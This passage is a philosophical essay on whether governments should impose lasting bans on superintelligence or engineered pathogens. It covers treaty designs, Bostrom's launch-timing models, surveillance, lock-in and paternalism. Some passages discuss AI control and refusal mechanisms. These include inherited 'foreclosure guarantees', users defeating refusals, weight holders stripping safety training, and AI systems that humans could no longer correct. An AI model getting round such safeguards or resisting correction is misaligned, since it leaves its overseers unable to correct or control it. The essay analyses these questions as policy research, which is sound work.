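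Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, describes it in Hardin as simply a demand for adequate safety measures, and denies that it proposes a ban in the usual sense. On this reading, governments would treat superintelligence somewhat like a new medicine, which a company has to test before selling. Ord likewise thinks ordinary standards of evidence should apply to anyone who would impose enormous risks on strangers.

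The comparison with medicine is fair on the burden of proof, but a drug company can start with a few dozen volunteers. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their ban, but they leave the details open and do not include the conditions in the treaty's clauses on revision and duration. They want researchers to have spent years successfully solving problems of *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. They also want an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. The last condition resembles the Antarctic rule that successors must set up a replacement before they lift the ban.

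Yet the same researchers expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, years of success with weaker systems can't show that the methods will work on the first dangerous one, and some of the evidence would come only after it was built. Reviewers would therefore need a science that predicts whether the methods will work, which AI researchers still lack. Under a ban, that lack is a reason to wait, though waiting may not help.

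A scientific consensus is also hard to recognise. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI outperformed people at every task. There is plainly no consensus now that superintelligence would be safe. But if that share fell to 15% in 2040, some governments would call that a consensus and others would not. A small minority of scientists could keep the ban in place if the threshold for consensus were high, but if it were low, researchers whose employers want to build the system might outvote the rest.

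Public buy-in is evidence of consent but weak evidence of safety. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Most third parties live outside the United States, and opinion in any country could change within weeks if people came to believe that an enemy was close to building it. The Statement deals with this reasonably well by requiring scientific agreement as well as public buy-in, so a frightened electorate could not lift the ban on its own. However, a hostile electorate could also keep out a technology that every expert thought safe.

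### Who holds the keys

Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council would decide all major changes by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Other governments could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. People in Brazil or Nigeria would be at risk if the ban were wrongly lifted, but they would have no vote on the decision. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that it reflects who holds power over AI and can act faster than a large one.

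Requiring both governments to agree makes them less likely to lift the ban on an unsafe technology. Suppose each would support lifting the ban on an unsafe technology 30% of the time and oppose lifting it on a safe one 30% of the time. With the numbers in the earlier example, letting one government decide alone would have an expected value of about −46, which is worse than a permanent ban. If both have to agree and their errors are independent, the chance of lifting the ban on an unsafe technology drops to 9%, the chance of keeping it on a safe one rises to 51%, and the expected value is about +4. But their errors would probably not be independent, because each government would be watching for signs that the other was about to leave.

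The veto also makes the ban harder to tighten. In an emergency the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. The limits may need tightening because the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, the same capability would take about 1/59,000 of the computing, and a limit of 10^24 operations would no longer stop much. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for this reason, though they say they are not excited about it. Inspectors would interview researchers who used to work on the banned topics or who work on closely related ones, and would track where they were employed.

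A member could leave the treaty by citing its supreme interests, the same formula as in the weapons conventions, but it would have to give twelve months' notice. Before leaving, it would also have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sabotage or even military strikes. It seems very unlikely that either superpower would surrender its chips before leaving. The drafters concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They also foresee that leaders may weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A government that abandoned it would be acting out of fear, possibly without any new evidence about whether the technology was safe.

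Plan A gives much less detail about how governments would decide. A critical post, also called *AI 2040*, argues that the plan contains only half of a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would track computing power and how each could destroy the other's, but it has almost no procedures for making decisions together. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, all training would first stop while governments negotiated. Afterwards, companies would have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but not to the models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If one government disliked another's research, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Once training resumed, research would therefore be permitted unless governments agreed to stop it, which is the reverse of Ord's moratorium.

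The plan is meant to keep the process reversible. But *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s in the plan's scenario. A parliament that wanted to undo that would have to find most of the population new jobs, or at least a new income. In the epilogue, people eventually hand over control to AI systems once they are certain that the systems are aligned. Handing over control would be about as irreversible as any decision can be, and people would have to make it on the evidence they had at the time.

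The group has since considered what one country could do alone. According to the AI Futures Project, several of its members published tentative proposals for American regulation in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Domestic rules would be easier to pass and repeal than a treaty, and they would leave the decision with one electorate.

### If the agreement collapses

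Plan A treats a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, as a serious option. It prefers its own proposal mainly because it expects a halt to end badly. It argues that treaties do not last forever, citing the START agreements on nuclear arms, which broke down after about thirty years. It says that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that the race would then resume in worse conditions than a planned restart would offer. Plan A would favour Plan S if the deal seemed stable and experiments on stronger models seemed unlikely to help with safety. This is Hanemann's question about whether people learn by waiting or by building, with the added worry that the halt may end too soon.

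Calling a ban permanent would not avoid the problem. Let *c* be the chance that a ban collapses while the technology is still unsafe. If successors otherwise make no mistakes, the revisable ban in the earlier example is worth 63 − 300*c*. A permanent ban with the same chance of collapse is worth −237*c*, because after a collapse people build the technology whether or not it is safe. The revisable ban is therefore better for every value of *c* below 1. When *c* is one half, the revisable ban is worth −87, the permanent ban −118.5, and building now −230. A permanent ban would be better only if it were less likely to collapse, which it might be if people who expected it to last stopped preparing for its end.

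Those figures depend on the technology being no more dangerous in the rush after a ban collapses than it was at the start. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* disputes this for AI. Under Plan A, countries would keep building data centres while holding back research, so a breakdown could set off a much faster surge than would have happened without the deal. The essay argues that if disaster was already 99% likely, speeding up progress a hundredfold could hardly increase the risk. But if the risk was only 10% because a shortage of computing power would have kept progress slow, the computing power built up under the deal could raise it dramatically. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, whose author helped write the plan, also rates a breakdown as a bigger and more neglected risk than secret projects.

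The plan addresses this by arranging for the computing power to be destroyed if the deal ends. China would put its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could most easily seize them. Each country would destroy its chips rather than let them be seized. American chips would also need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, accepts that building the data centres is a good idea only if faster research brings large benefits, inspectors can verify what the chips are doing and the arrangement for destroying them is reliable.

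Scher and colleagues also chose to keep the chips, though under inspection and without the extra building, so that people could go on using existing AI. They acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty might then need little time to build superintelligence, whereas it might need a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Later generations could lift the ban quickly once superintelligence was safe, but a single government could break it almost as quickly before then.

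## The view that lasting bans do more harm than good

People who hold this view think a ban lasting for generations would do more harm than it prevented, even if they agree that superintelligence or an engineered pathogen could cause a catastrophe. Later generations would lose whatever good the technology could have done. A state that could stop everyone on Earth from building something for decades might also be as dangerous as the technology it banned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written at length about both problems, although he also made one of the best-known arguments for worldwide surveillance.

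### A future that stops early

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom defined an *existential catastrophe* as the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He included *permanent stagnation*, in which humanity survives but never reaches *technological maturity*, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. By this definition, a million more years of life much like today's would be a catastrophe, because people could have had far longer and healthier lives, and perhaps settlements around other stars.

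A permanent ban on superintelligence would then be a catastrophe if humanity needs superintelligence to reach maturity. The forum post *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that it does, because the scientific and coordination problems on the way to maturity far exceed present human abilities. (Longtermists give great weight to the far future.) The post also argues that a world without advanced AI would stagnate and remain exposed to natural hazards such as asteroids.

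But people with thousands of years to work on these problems might solve them without superintelligence. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

Even if the post is right, the loss comes from never building superintelligence rather than from building it late. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that someone who wants to maximize total well-being should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. A person who agrees with him about stagnation could therefore support a five-century ban, as long as someone would eventually lift it.

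### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, which some opponents have compared it to.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he supposes, the average person has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives an expected 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, further years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases the average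 remaining lifespan if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The threshold is so high because people would be staking 40 years to win 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, they would be staking 40 years to win 60, and the threshold would fall to 33%.

The model assumes that everyone would get the new medicine, that an extra year of life is worth the same no matter how many years a person already has, and that no other research would lengthen lives much. Bostrom relaxes the last two assumptions in later versions. He acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He also calculates that the best launch date could be decades later if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing. A ban on superintelligence that left medical research and weaker AI alone would therefore harm people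 less than the 97% figure suggests.

The model's case against delay also becomes much weaker once developers can choose when to launch. Suppose that a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that safety research reduces this risk by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, people now alive would do best to wait a little over nine years, until the risk had fallen to about 19%. If the risk started at 20%, they should wait only about eight months. In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety research will go fastest once developers have a system they could deploy. He concludes that they should probably build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

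A launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone looks acceptable only because the calculation leaves out future generations, which Bostrom says he has left for later work. He mentions a simple model by Binder (2021) that compares the danger of launching superintelligence with other dangers that build up while humanity waits. In that model, people should stop waiting when another year of safety work would improve the chance of success by no more than that year's risk of another catastrophe. If this other risk is 0.1% a year and safety research progresses as before, the best wait is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is below 1%.

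Successors also affect the choice between launching now and never launching. If later generations would live a total of a million years for each person now alive, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, adding a million to both sides of the inequality lowers the threshold from 97% to about 0.14%. If superintelligence would make those later lives twice as good, the threshold rises to about 50%. Someone who cares about successors therefore has a strong reason to wait, but may also have a strong one not to wait forever.

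The model in the 2026 paper is of little use for judging whether a ban should be permanent, because it leaves out people not yet born. Nearly everyone now alive will be dead in a century, so they would lose the same from a hundred-year ban as from a permanent one. Only people born later would lose more from the permanent ban.

### Häggström's reply

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who regards Bostrom as a major influence, attacked the paper in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks that by considering only existing people, Bostrom can promote a reckless policy and still deny recommending it. Bostrom says the analysis alone implies no particular policy, but Häggström doubts that policymakers will read it so carefully. He holds researchers responsible for which questions they publish on first.

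Häggström also objects that the model counts years of life and mostly ignores what people want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95% risk, or even a 1% risk, of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Many of them care about people who are not yet born. A defender of the model could answer that ordinary people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism. He adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

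This is a strong objection to launching superintelligence soon. It gives less support to a permanent ban, because a majority in 2026 cannot consent on behalf of people in 2200 to never having the technology. Häggström could reply that imposing a risk of death requires people's consent but withholding an invention does not. That seems right as long as a later majority can lift the ban, but an irreversible ban would prevent any later majority from giving the consent he asks for.

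### Delays that never end

A government could also end up with a permanent ban without ever choosing one. Bostrom lists this among the ways a short pause could go wrong. In one scenario he describes, people intend to launch the technology but always prefer to do it a little later. Each time the launch date arrives, they decide it is too soon and set another.

In the second case, everyone is consistent, but the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, so they do best by waiting a few decades. By then, a new group in the same position is in charge, and it also does best by waiting. Each group delays for a sensible period, but as a result the launch never happens.

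Bostrom thinks competition between developers would normally keep a ban on superintelligence from becoming permanent by accident. The danger is greater if one developer dominates, or if an international body has wide discretion over the timing of development. A strict worldwide ban would be the least likely to be broken but the most likely to become permanent by accident, because development could not continue in any country. How easily a ban could be reversed also depends on why it was passed. If officials stopped development over a particular technical fault, they could restart it once engineers had fixed the fault. A ban would be harder to reverse if a mass movement had made the whole idea of superintelligence shameful.

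Experts have raised the same worry about *digital minds*, computer systems capable of subjective experience. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, enforceability aside. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median answer was 5, and only 8 of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad. Supporters wanted time to study consciousness and prepare institutions. One argument against a moratorium was that it could become permanent, which would be a major loss if digital minds would be a great good.

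That "if" matters because respondents disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good overall. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. If nobody ever creates digital minds, there is no victim, whereas a patient who dies for want of a cure is one. Only someone who thinks that additional good lives make the world better would consider it a great loss.

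### An option that successors would refuse

How much future generations lose from a ban also depends on why options are valuable. If options matter only for their results, people in 2100 lose nothing from a ban they would have chosen to keep. But if they would have built a safe superintelligence and used it to cure most diseases, the ban deprives them of those cures.

Having a choice may also matter in itself. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that fasting differs from starving, although both mean going without food, because a person who fasts could choose to eat. Similarly, successors who considered superintelligence and refused it would be choosing what kind of world to live in, and they would lose that choice if they could not build it. This loss seems significant for a technology that could transform most of human life, but tiny for a plague weapon, since having the chance to release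 one improves hardly anyone's life.

### A bomb made from glass and a battery

The second complaint against lasting bans is about what enforcing them requires. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

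Bostrom illustrates the danger with nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that makes them possible. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Governments could not have hidden the method for long, because physics students would have kept rediscovering it. After a few cities had been destroyed, the survivors might have banned glass, paid informants, raided homes and executed people on the spot for having forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario because the alternative is that society collapses.

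The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

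- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law.
- No institution can reliably get governments to cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom concentrates on remedies that would change the first two features. Better preventive policing would stop crimes before anyone committed them. For the easiest kinds of mass destruction, this would require surveillance of everyone, everywhere, in real time. He describes a device worn around the neck, with cameras and microphones that would let officials intervene at the first sign of a forbidden project. In some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the dangerous technology was invented. Stronger global governance would deal with dangers that governments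 create, such as an arms race in which whoever strikes first wins.

Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true or that it settles whether surveillance is desirable. But a police state that would be out of proportion to most dangers could be justified if the only alternative were losing city after city.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 reply also called *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects instead that some technologies reduce the danger of others, so a technology may be disastrous only if people discover it too early. For example, engineered viruses would be much less frightening if factories could produce vaccines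 within days. A lasting ban might then prevent people from developing the remedy for a danger they still face. But the essay also assumes that nobody knows how risky a technology is before inventing it, which makes it hard to deliberately develop technologies in a safe order.

### A government that never falls

Worldwide surveillance could also help a tyranny survive. In his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century had not lasted. The Nazis lost a war. In the Soviet Union and China, the dictators died, and later leaders no longer believed in the system enough to maintain it by the same methods. People under these governments could also see that foreigners were richer and freer.

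Caplan argued that new technology might close these ways out. Better surveillance would expose dissent, tests of personality or loyalty could keep doubters out of the leadership, and longer lives would delay changes of leader. A world government would also have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours to embarrass it. He guessed, without a statistical basis, that a totalitarian world government had about a 5% chance of emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He meant the figure as a warning to people who thought stronger world government was the safe response to other catastrophes.

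Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman took the argument much further in "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), concluding that an institution run by AI systems as capable as people could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and reinterpret the founders' instructions. An AI-run institution could avoid this by keeping many exact copies of its instructions, using error correction to repair damaged ones, and consulting a preserved AI system about what the founders had meant.

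A government that used these methods to enforce a ban would bind its successors far more tightly than any constitution has. But the methods rely on advanced AI, so a strict ban on advanced AI would prevent this kind of lock-in if it also applied to governments. The main danger is a government that forbids advanced AI to everyone else and keeps it for its police. Bostrom makes a similar point about national security exemptions, which could push AI work into the military, reduce democratic oversight and make a coup easier. A ban on pathogens would not prevent lock-in, since a government could use advanced AI to enforce it.

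Lasting tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition, as the chapter *Endgame Philosophy* in Calamity Theory points out. The chapter draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that totalitarian ideologies aim to transform human nature. People who defend a ban because it reduces existential risk therefore have to subtract from that reduction any risk of lasting tyranny that enforcement adds. Suppose a ban would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%, but enforcing it would create a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. If both outcomes are equally bad, the ban reduces the total risk by about three percentage points instead of eight. An 8% chance of permanent tyranny would cancel the benefit.

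### Guarantees that AI systems pass on

A government might try to avoid mass surveillance by making its machines refuse to do certain things. Patell and Guest (2026) examine this idea for a different purpose in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They worry that other countries might attack the United States to stop it from acquiring AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. The United States could reassure those countries by giving up the ability to use its AI to threaten them in this way. Patell and Guest call this kind of action a *foreclosure guarantee*.

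One version would guarantee that American AI systems lack dangerous abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons. Another would guarantee that the systems refuse to use those abilities even if their operator asks. Either version would bind later American governments as well as the one that adopted it.

AI systems already help build their replacements, so a guarantee covering only one system would soon be worthless. A system that would not design a weapon itself might help engineers build another system that would. Patell and Guest therefore consider a rule that passes from each system to the next. System *n* would help create system *n* + 1 only if the new system carried the same guarantee, including the rule about its own successor. If every system obeyed, the first guarantee would protect other countries indefinitely.

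Nobody knows how to reliably guarantee that AI systems will refuse to help develop a banned technology and that their successors will refuse too. Users can already get AI systems to do things that developers tried to prevent, and people with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. If each system had a 99% chance of passing the guarantee on to the next, the chance of it surviving a hundred such steps would be only about 37%. Foreign governments would also have to confirm that the known systems carried the guarantee and that no secret systems existed. And because ordinary scientific discoveries can have military uses, a strict guarantee might stop AI from helping with much valuable research.

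A method that did work would also be dangerous, because it would preserve whatever principle its designers chose. That principle might be respect for other countries' sovereignty, but a ruling party could use the same method to make every future system protect the party's power. Well-meaning designers could also choose badly. A rule never to undermine a foreign government might prevent people in 2090 from using AI to help the victims of a genocide.

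Patell and Guest recognise this danger. They add that the ability to change an AI system's goals is often considered necessary for preventing accidents, and that the mechanism would deliberately suppress it. A government that wanted protection from uncontrolled AI might then spread systems around the world that humans could no longer correct.

The same would be true if governments used inherited guarantees to enforce a ban on pathogens. Every AI system would refuse to help make a forbidden virus, and no one would need to put cameras in people's homes. But if scientists later found that the virus could cure a disease, they might be unable to make the systems help. Letting humans change the rule would avoid this, but it would also let an aggressive government remove the rule. Patell and Guest offer a partial solution in the military case. Rivals may need reassurance only until they catch up,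 so a guarantee could last for years rather than forever.

### How cheap the forbidden technology is

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on the research that leads to superintelligence, think fears of tyranny are exaggerated. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that governments already regulate an enormous number of things and have banned dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. They argue that one more ban would matter a lot to AI companies but add very little to state power. They also point out that treaties on nuclear arms did not lead to totalitarianism, and that their proposed treaties would forbid governments to build superintelligence too.

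They are right that counting banned technologies is a poor way to measure how free people are. How much a ban intrudes on people depends much more on what someone needs to break it.

| Forbidden technology | What a maker needs | What enforcers have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Reactors, enrichment plants and stores of fuel |
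| Engineered pathogens | Skilled staff, a laboratory and suitable DNA | Laboratories and DNA suppliers |
| Advanced AI today | Huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity | Chip factories and large data centres |
| Advanced AI on a laptop | A laptop and the right methods | Homes and offices everywhere |
| Bostrom's imaginary bomb | Glass, metal and a battery | Almost everyone, almost all the time |

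In the first three rows, enforcers can concentrate on a limited number of places. Bostrom suggests ways to keep this true of biology. Governments could allow a small number of closely monitored companies to make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Governments could also check the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories. These measures would inconvenience biologists but hardly affect anyone else.

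Yudkowsky and Soares place AI in the same group for now. They concede that if chips and methods keep improving, people might be able to do significant AI development on a consumer laptop in ten years, so they propose stopping those improvements.

Suppose a dangerous system now needs 100,000 advanced chips for three months. If the computing required keeps falling threefold each year, as it has recently, two such chips would be enough after ten years. If a ban on research slowed the fall to a factor of 1.2 a year, the system would still need about 16,000 chips after ten years, and inspectors could still find them. Two chips would be enough only after about sixty years.

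Their reply therefore works well for the first few decades of a ban but less well for a permanent one. A government that wanted to keep the technology expensive forever would have to stop nearly all progress in methods. A mathematician can work out new methods on paper, so enforcement would have to extend to researchers' notebooks and conversations. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no time limit, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. A temporary ban would avoid the worst of this intrusion if people learned to control superintelligence before anyone could build it at home.

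However, the technology would also become cheap without a ban, and probably much sooner. If a government never restricted AI, laptops in 2040 might be able to run AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and the government might then introduce the surveillance that opponents of bans fear. A ban on research could postpone that by decades. In this respect, a ban does more harm than good only if continued research would have produced a defence, such as a controlled superintelligence that could block attacks without controlling people, before the dangerous technology became widely available.

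## Whether denying access is protection or paternalism

Governments that withhold a technology from future generations usually say they are protecting people, and their critics often call this paternalism. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of "cosmic-scale paternalism" towards future people. It imagines descendants who think the best life is spent in a digital pod, in a simulated world with an AI companion, and asks whether anyone alive now has the right to prevent that. The charge of paternalism is serious in the case of the pods but much weaker for an engineered virus, which would infect people without their consent.

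### Who would bear the harm

| Who bears the harm | Example | What a foreclosure would be |
|---|---|---|
| Only willing users | Adults in 2100 live in pods that shorten their lives | Paternalistic |
| Unwilling contemporaries | A laboratory in 2050 releases a virus | Protective |
| People born later | A government in 2050 chooses cheap energy that will cause a disaster in 2250 | Protective, if a policy can wrong people whose existence depends on it |
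| Everyone, after a majority has voted for the risk | Voters in 2060 approve a superintelligence that may kill everyone | Protective towards some people and paternalistic towards others |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism counts interference as paternalistic only if concern for the person's own good is the sole reason for it. A ban on pods for the sake of their users would meet that condition. It would still be paternalistic if it forbade companies to make pods instead of forbidding people to use them. The entry counts a similar ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, as paternalistic because informed smokers accept the harm.

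Most technologies affect several groups, and Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, argues that one act can be paternalistic towards some of the people it affects but not others. He also considers the view that paternalism lies in the reasons for an act rather than in the act. That view makes it easier to describe a parliament whose members vote for the same law for different reasons, or a law that people still support after the original reason has gone. Suppose a parliament bans pods in 2040 because a faulty model catches fire and kills the neighbours. Engineers fix the fault, but in 2090 the parliament keeps the same ban because its members despise life in a pod. Its supporters now have only a paternalistic reason for it.

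One way to judge a mixed case is to set aside every reason that concerns successors' own good and ask whether the danger to third parties would justify the foreclosure by itself. Grill discusses a similar proposal by the philosopher John Kleinig. If the remaining reasons pass the five tests for protective foreclosure, it matters little that some supporters also had paternalistic motives.

### When nine in ten vote for the risk

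Suppose that in 2060 the world has seven billion adults and three billion children. All the adults vote on whether to build a superintelligence that has a 5% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise end most disease and poverty, and 90% vote to build it. People in the 2020s could have prevented this by making the technology unavailable.

The 6.3 billion people who voted for the project have accepted the risk to themselves, so preventing it for their own good would be paternalistic. Preventing it for the sake of the 700 million adults who voted against it and the three billion children who had no vote would be protective, because they never agreed to the risk. These 3.7 billion people are 37% of the population. The project has a 5% chance of killing all of them and a 95% chance of killing none, which amounts to 185 million expected deaths.

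Supporters of the project might say that the generation as a whole had consented. In the 1980s, several leading opponents of paternalism similarly argued that a law most people want, such as one requiring fluoride in drinking water, is not paternalistic towards the minority if its purpose is to benefit the majority who consent. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* objects that this overlooks the minority's liberty. A majority keen on self-improvement could impose a strict health regime on everyone, and the minority would still be living under it against their will. The voters of 2060 could likewise say truthfully that they were not being paternalistic towards the dissenters, because the project was mainly for other people's benefit, but that would hardly justify risking the dissenters' lives.

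Consent is also different from a vote. A patient's agreement can justify operating on her, but a vote by the other patients on the ward can't. A group has no mind, so it can't literally agree to anything, and the paper therefore treats "group consent" as a metaphor for a rule about when a policy may bind people who reject it.

The paper finds that such a rule has to consider more than how many people agree. In its example, some members of a group often choose an unhealthy option and the rest hardly ever do. The rest agree to a ban because they think it will be good for the others. The paper argues that their agreement can't replace the others' consent, however many of them agree. Similarly, many parents in 2060 might vote for superintelligence because they expect their children to benefit. Parents may accept dangerous surgery for a child who would otherwise die, but most of these voters'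 children would be healthy and could decide for themselves within 18 years.

The paper concludes that a fair rule would consider people's motives and how the burdens and benefits fall on them, as well as the share who agree. Under this rule, a 10% minority might have to accept fluoride, because the burden on them is small. They would have a much stronger claim against a 5% risk of death, but probably not a veto, since they would share in the cures, and stopping the project would leave some of the 6.3 billion to die of diseases it might have ended. A large majority therefore makes the project easier to defend, even though the dissenters haven't consented to the risk.

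A majority cannot consent on behalf of people born after the vote. If every adult agreed to the project, and there were no children and never would be, the danger would fall only on people who had accepted it, and preventing the project would be as paternalistic as banning the pods. No real generation is like that, because people are born every day.

### Choices made in ignorance or under pressure

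The 6.3 billion may also have voted without knowing the facts. *Soft paternalism* is the view that the state may interfere with someone for their own good only to check whether they are acting knowingly and voluntarily. Mill's example was a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may hold him back, but if he knows the danger and still wants to cross, the passer-by must let him go. *Hard paternalism* would sometimes allow the passer-by to stop him even then.

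If the developers had hidden a failed safety test, the voters would be like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. A soft paternalist could suspend the project until the voters had seen the results and voted again. But destroying the technology permanently would go much too far, because the voters could then never make the informed choice that soft paternalists promise to respect.

People in the 2020s can't intervene directly in 2060, but they can leave a record of the danger, or a ban that their successors may lift only after publishing the safety evidence. Soft paternalism supports these measures much better than it supports a permanent ban.

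The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. If people in 2100 entered the pods to live longer, but the pods were shortening their lives, someone willing to correct only factual mistakes could intervene. That person would have to leave them alone if they knew the pods were shortening their lives and preferred simulated romance to a longer life.

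Successors could also know all the facts but feel unable to refuse. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* uses the example of laws against duelling, which the American philosopher Richard Arneson discussed. A man may accept a challenge to save his honour and still wish that nobody could challenge him. Similarly, the governments of 2060 might race to build superintelligence because they feel unable to stay out. If each would rather that nobody could build it, taking the option from all of them would give them what they want, and it would be odd to call that paternalism. But people in the 2020s can only guess at those preferences, and some governments may want a race because they expect to win it.

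### Whether distrust is an insult

Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong mainly because it shows distrust of another person's judgement. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong holds that it treats adults as unable to pursue their own good effectively, and so fails to respect them as free and equal. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, finds this plausible up to a point, but thinks it would rule out some legitimate policies for cases where people will predictably neglect their own well-being. Quong's argument concerns interference for people's own good, so it counts against a ban on pods but not obviously against a ban on a virus.

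The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin has a broader account, which Cornell quotes in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*. She holds that people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for someone else's because they think theirs is better. The judgement may concern the other person's interests or anything else that is legitimately that person's to control. On this view, someone who takes over a colleague's question in an academic discussion to see it put properly acts paternalistically, even if they aren't doing it for the colleague's benefit.

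One problem with protective foreclosure is that it could insult later generations, even if its only purpose is to protect third parties. Governments are normally responsible for protecting people from dangerous laboratories. If people in the 2020s destroy a virus because they expect the governments of 2050 to neglect that duty, they are taking over a responsibility that belongs to those governments.

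Cornell agrees that paternalism is a kind of insult, but thinks the insult comes from what an act expresses rather than from its motive. In one of his examples, a park ranger protects delicate lichens by banning climbing on some rocks, including a difficult ledge where climbers have recently had accidents. The ranger never thought about the climbers, but Cornell thinks they could still plausibly call the rule paternalistic. On this view, sincerely wanting to protect third parties is not a complete defence against the charge of paternalism.

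Nobody has legitimate control over whether strangers live or die. But the governments of 2050 may only want to decide for themselves how to protect strangers, rather than claim a right to endanger them.

A better reply is that paternalism, on Shiffrin's account, requires believing that one's own judgement is better in some respect, and people who deny later generations access need not believe that. If fifty laboratories can release a pathogen, the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake can be high even if each is as careful as the best laboratory today. People in the 2020s can admit that they would make the same mistakes just as often, and that they are giving up the virus themselves for that reason. Similarly, a bank's directors do not insult its managers by requiring two signatures on large payments, because the directors need not think their own judgement is better.

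It matters for this reply whether the people denying access also give up the technology themselves. Cornell imagines two friends who smoke, have often tried to quit together and are flying to a remote part of Canada. One secretly removes all the cigarettes they packed, including his own. Cornell thinks this may be acceptable, but that it would look quite different if that friend didn't smoke. He adds that people may not shackle others just because they have shackled themselves. So accepting the same restriction can remove much of the insult, but the danger to third parties still has to justify it.

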